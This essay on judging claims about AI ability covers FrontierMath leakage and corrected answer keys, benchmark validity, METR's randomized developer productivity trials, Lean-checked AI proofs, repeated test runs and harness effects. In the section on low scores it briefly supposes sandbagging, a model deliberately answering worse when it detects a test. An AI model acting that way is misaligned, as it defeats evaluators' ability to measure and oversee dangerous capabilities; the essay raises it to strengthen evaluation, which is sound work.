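FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, shows how hard it is to be sure whether a developer's access to test problems has raised its models' scores. OpenAI paid for the collection and has 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, along with their solutions. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it has, they should do better on those. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems that OpenAI had and 42% of those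 it did not. Neither difference was statistically significant.

So there is no sign of cheating, but the two groups of problems may not be equally hard. An auditor could check this with Zhang and Stadie's remedy for leaks in forecasting tests, by running a model from a company that never had access to the problems. If that model also did much better on the 20 withheld problems, they are easier, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 55% would be less reassuring.

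A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so open problems avoid the difficulty of memorization, at least for a while. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures by October 29, many of them in one OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Those proofs may enter the training data of later models. Epoch plans to drop any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

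A model can also recombine published methods. Mathematicians do this too, and Adamczewski and Bloom say it can take experts some time to decide whether a proof contains a new idea.

### Does the test measure what the claim says?

A benchmark has construct validity if a high score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles about language model benchmarks, warns that weak links between tasks and abilities can lead to unsupported scientific claims and misdirected policy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity requires that two tests of the same ability rank models similarly, and discriminant validity requires that a test agree less with tests of other abilities. The second check is likely to be hard for AI benchmarks to pass, since a newer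 model is often better at nearly everything.

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page puts the final count at 42%. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 and removed seven. If all 19 had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62%. Models' scores rose across the board on the corrected version, so the original scores had understated their ability. In October Epoch also reviewed eight other benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

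A sound test can still cover much less than the claim based on it. GPT-6 Astra took two tests of research mathematics in the autumn of 2026. One of them, run by a group of mathematicians called First Proof (2026), used problems that already had short solutions.

| | First Proof, third round | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10, with known solutions of at most 12 pages | 68, all unsolved |
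| Limit per attempt | 24 hours for the whole set | 72 hours and $300 |
| Marking | 30 experts who did not know which system wrote what | Lean |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 2 of 68 |

A company could truthfully say that its model solves 70% of research problems or 3% of them, depending on which problems it used. Either figure is informative only with a description of the problems.

Claims about AI coding ability often rest on the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled METR researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If each line is worth less, the gain in output is smaller. Suppose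 eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^a, where a is the weight of coding in research. If a is one-third, output doubles. If half of the new lines are padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and output has risen by 59%.

Other records suggest that the extra code has drawbacks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster.

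### Developers who felt faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial that tested whether people who regularly use AI tools can tell whether the tools help them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They did 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

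Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The result was less certain than the headline because the 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, and 16 experts working on code they know well may not resemble other programmers. But the gap between impression and measurement is large and resembles Oskamp's finding that readers of a case file became more confident but not more accurate.

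METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original programmers finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

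To see how this hides a speedup, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI cuts six of them to 57 minutes each and the other four to 30, saving 23% of her time overall. If she submits only the first six, because she doesn't want to do the others by hand, the trial will show a saving of 5%. METR's sample made AI look worse by leaving out its best cases, the opposite of the bias in Jensen's sample of funds, which made managers look better by leaving out failures.

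Although the programmers' estimates were badly calibrated in the first trial, the programmers seem to have had some discrimination, in the forecasting sense of being able to tell which tasks AI would speed up more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger TFD, estimated from the later data a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

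Surveys still rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people, so both results could be right. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

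### One proof can be enough

In stock market forecasting, the field Cowles studied, a single correct call is very weak evidence of skill. If an unskilled forecaster gets half of his calls right and a skilled one gets 60%, one correct call raises the odds that a forecaster is skilled by a factor of only 1.2.

Unlike a correct prediction, a correct proof can't be a lucky guess. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials, which implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and that the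 proof checker Lean accepted it.

When Aaronson (2026) wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because Lean had checked it and because other experts had read and understood it. Neither reason depends on the system's track record. Even if the system had failed many times before, the theorem would still be true, and the system would still have been able to prove it.

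The certificate covers only the exact statement that Lean checked. A program could in principle redefine a term in a conjecture to make the conjecture trivially true, and Adamczewski and Bloom's checker rejects any submission that does so. People can also misread a correct theorem. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the PSI proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. Aaronson replied that the proof ruled out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

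A single proof also doesn't show how often a system succeeds. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page accurately calls such results "an existence proof" that AI can contribute to mathematics. OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-generated results a few weeks earlier, and Aaronson was surprised that this conjecture was not among them. "Surely they tried it," he wrote. If they did, outsiders can't see the failure. He also didn't know how much of the credit belonged to PSI's software and how much to the model.

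Whether a system's failures matter depends on the use. A mathematician who wants to prove one theorem can discard the failed proofs, because Lean identifies them so she doesn't have to. An office manager who wants accurate reports has no such checker, so she needs to know how accurate the reports are on average.

### Running it again

Unlike Babson, an AI model can take the same test repeatedly. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts on their conjectures with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, and it settled five of them in at least one attempt.

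| Erdős problem | Subject | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates in graph theory | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solves the first two reliably and the last two only sometimes. Adamczewski and Bloom also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, and every attempt failed. That is about three attempts per conjecture, which is too few to show that the model can't solve them. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

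Repeating a test can also show that a model is more consistent than its average score alone would indicate. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and ran each task three times. The model passed 58 of the 63 runs (92%) and passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so three of its five failures were on one task. It passed 97% of the runs on the other 20 tasks.

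An auditor who repeats a test has to avoid counting only the best results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* article reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the old Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but 17% if one counts every problem it got right at least once. Repetition also doesn't correct a biased test. If the answers have leaked into a model's training data, its score will be too high in every run.

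### When a low score means little

A poor result from an AI system may be due to how it was tested. A model needs software around it, called a harness, to run its tools, store its notes and feed its results back to it. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. With a harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% and cost less.

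At First Proof, a harness called ProofCouncil raised Astra's result from seven problems to nine and the cost from $36 to $1,888. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page lists a more powerful harness, more computing time and a different set of problems as possible reasons why OpenAI's scores for its own models differed from Epoch's. But on another set of open conjectures, neither a more elaborate harness nor a library of papers improved on the results of a simple harness.

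A test's format can also hide a model's ability. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, so their 3% may be far too low as a measure of mathematical ability. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if its training had taught it to answer worse when it detects a test. A low score alone can't rule this out.

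For these reasons, a test that finds no skill is weaker evidence against an AI system than it was against Jensen's fund managers, who were doing their usual job and had every reason to try. But this difference doesn't hold for all human experts, since the first ones Tetlock tested also had little incentive to try hard.

Someone choosing a product may not care how well a model could do with a perfect harness. If the version on sale fails at a firm's work, the firm should not buy it, even if the model's developers could get better results from it.

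AI models are replaced too quickly to build up a record like that of Cowles's best agency, which he followed for 40 years. Hong and colleagues published their results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on October 26, 2026, and within a month Epoch had tested the successors of both. An auditor therefore has to set many tasks in a few days instead of tracking a model for years. This works for programming, but not for skills that take years to show, such as beating the stock market by a small margin.

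### How long should doubt last?

The main findings of Cowles and Meehl held up for decades, while results on FrontierMath's Tier 4 went out of date in months.

| Best result | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

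The fourth score comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for June. The last comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement rounds it to 98%. The corrected version has 41 private problems, so Astra missed one. The corrections explain part of the rise between the third and fourth rows, but not the earlier rise from 5% to 38% or the later rise to 97.6%.

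Someone who had learned from Tetlock to expect little change would have done badly at predicting when AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner on November 19, 2026, where someone asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from a proof. He advised against being sure of such things. He woke the next morning to the news that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version, in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

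But the doubters have often been right about the specific claim they questioned. The bots' draw with professional forecasters in 2026 doesn't show that language models could already match people in 2024, as some researchers said then. The programmers in METR's first trial were wrong to think their AI tools made them faster, even if later tools did. An auditor who accepted every claim because AI was improving would have accepted both of these claims.

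The two positions are compatible if we date each verdict and name the system tested. "GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of these problems" will stay true, whereas "AI can't do research mathematics" needed rechecking every few months and was false by 2026. The trend is a better baseline than this year's score for questions about next year's models.

AI has improved at different rates in different kinds of work. Scores on the Tier 4 mathematics problems rose from about 5% to almost 100%, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. One plausible reason is that some work provides prompt, clear feedback, which Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for people to develop reliable intuition. A computer can mark a mathematical answer or run a program's tests at once, so developers can train a model on millions of marked attempts. Nobody can mark an architect's drawings that easily.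 If this explanation is right, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon AI will do office work, though the gap could close quickly if someone found an easy way to mark that work.

The right amount of doubt also depends on what the developer is claiming. Finley and the newsletters claimed to have a skill, so the auditor's caution worked against them. But an AI developer may want to show that its model lacks a dangerous skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. An auditor who assumes no skill until somebody demonstrates it would then be accepting the developer's claim by default. In that case the auditor should check the low score by asking how hard the testers tried to raise it. Changing the harness raised the same model's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%, so a weapons test with a single basic harness would be poor evidence of safety.
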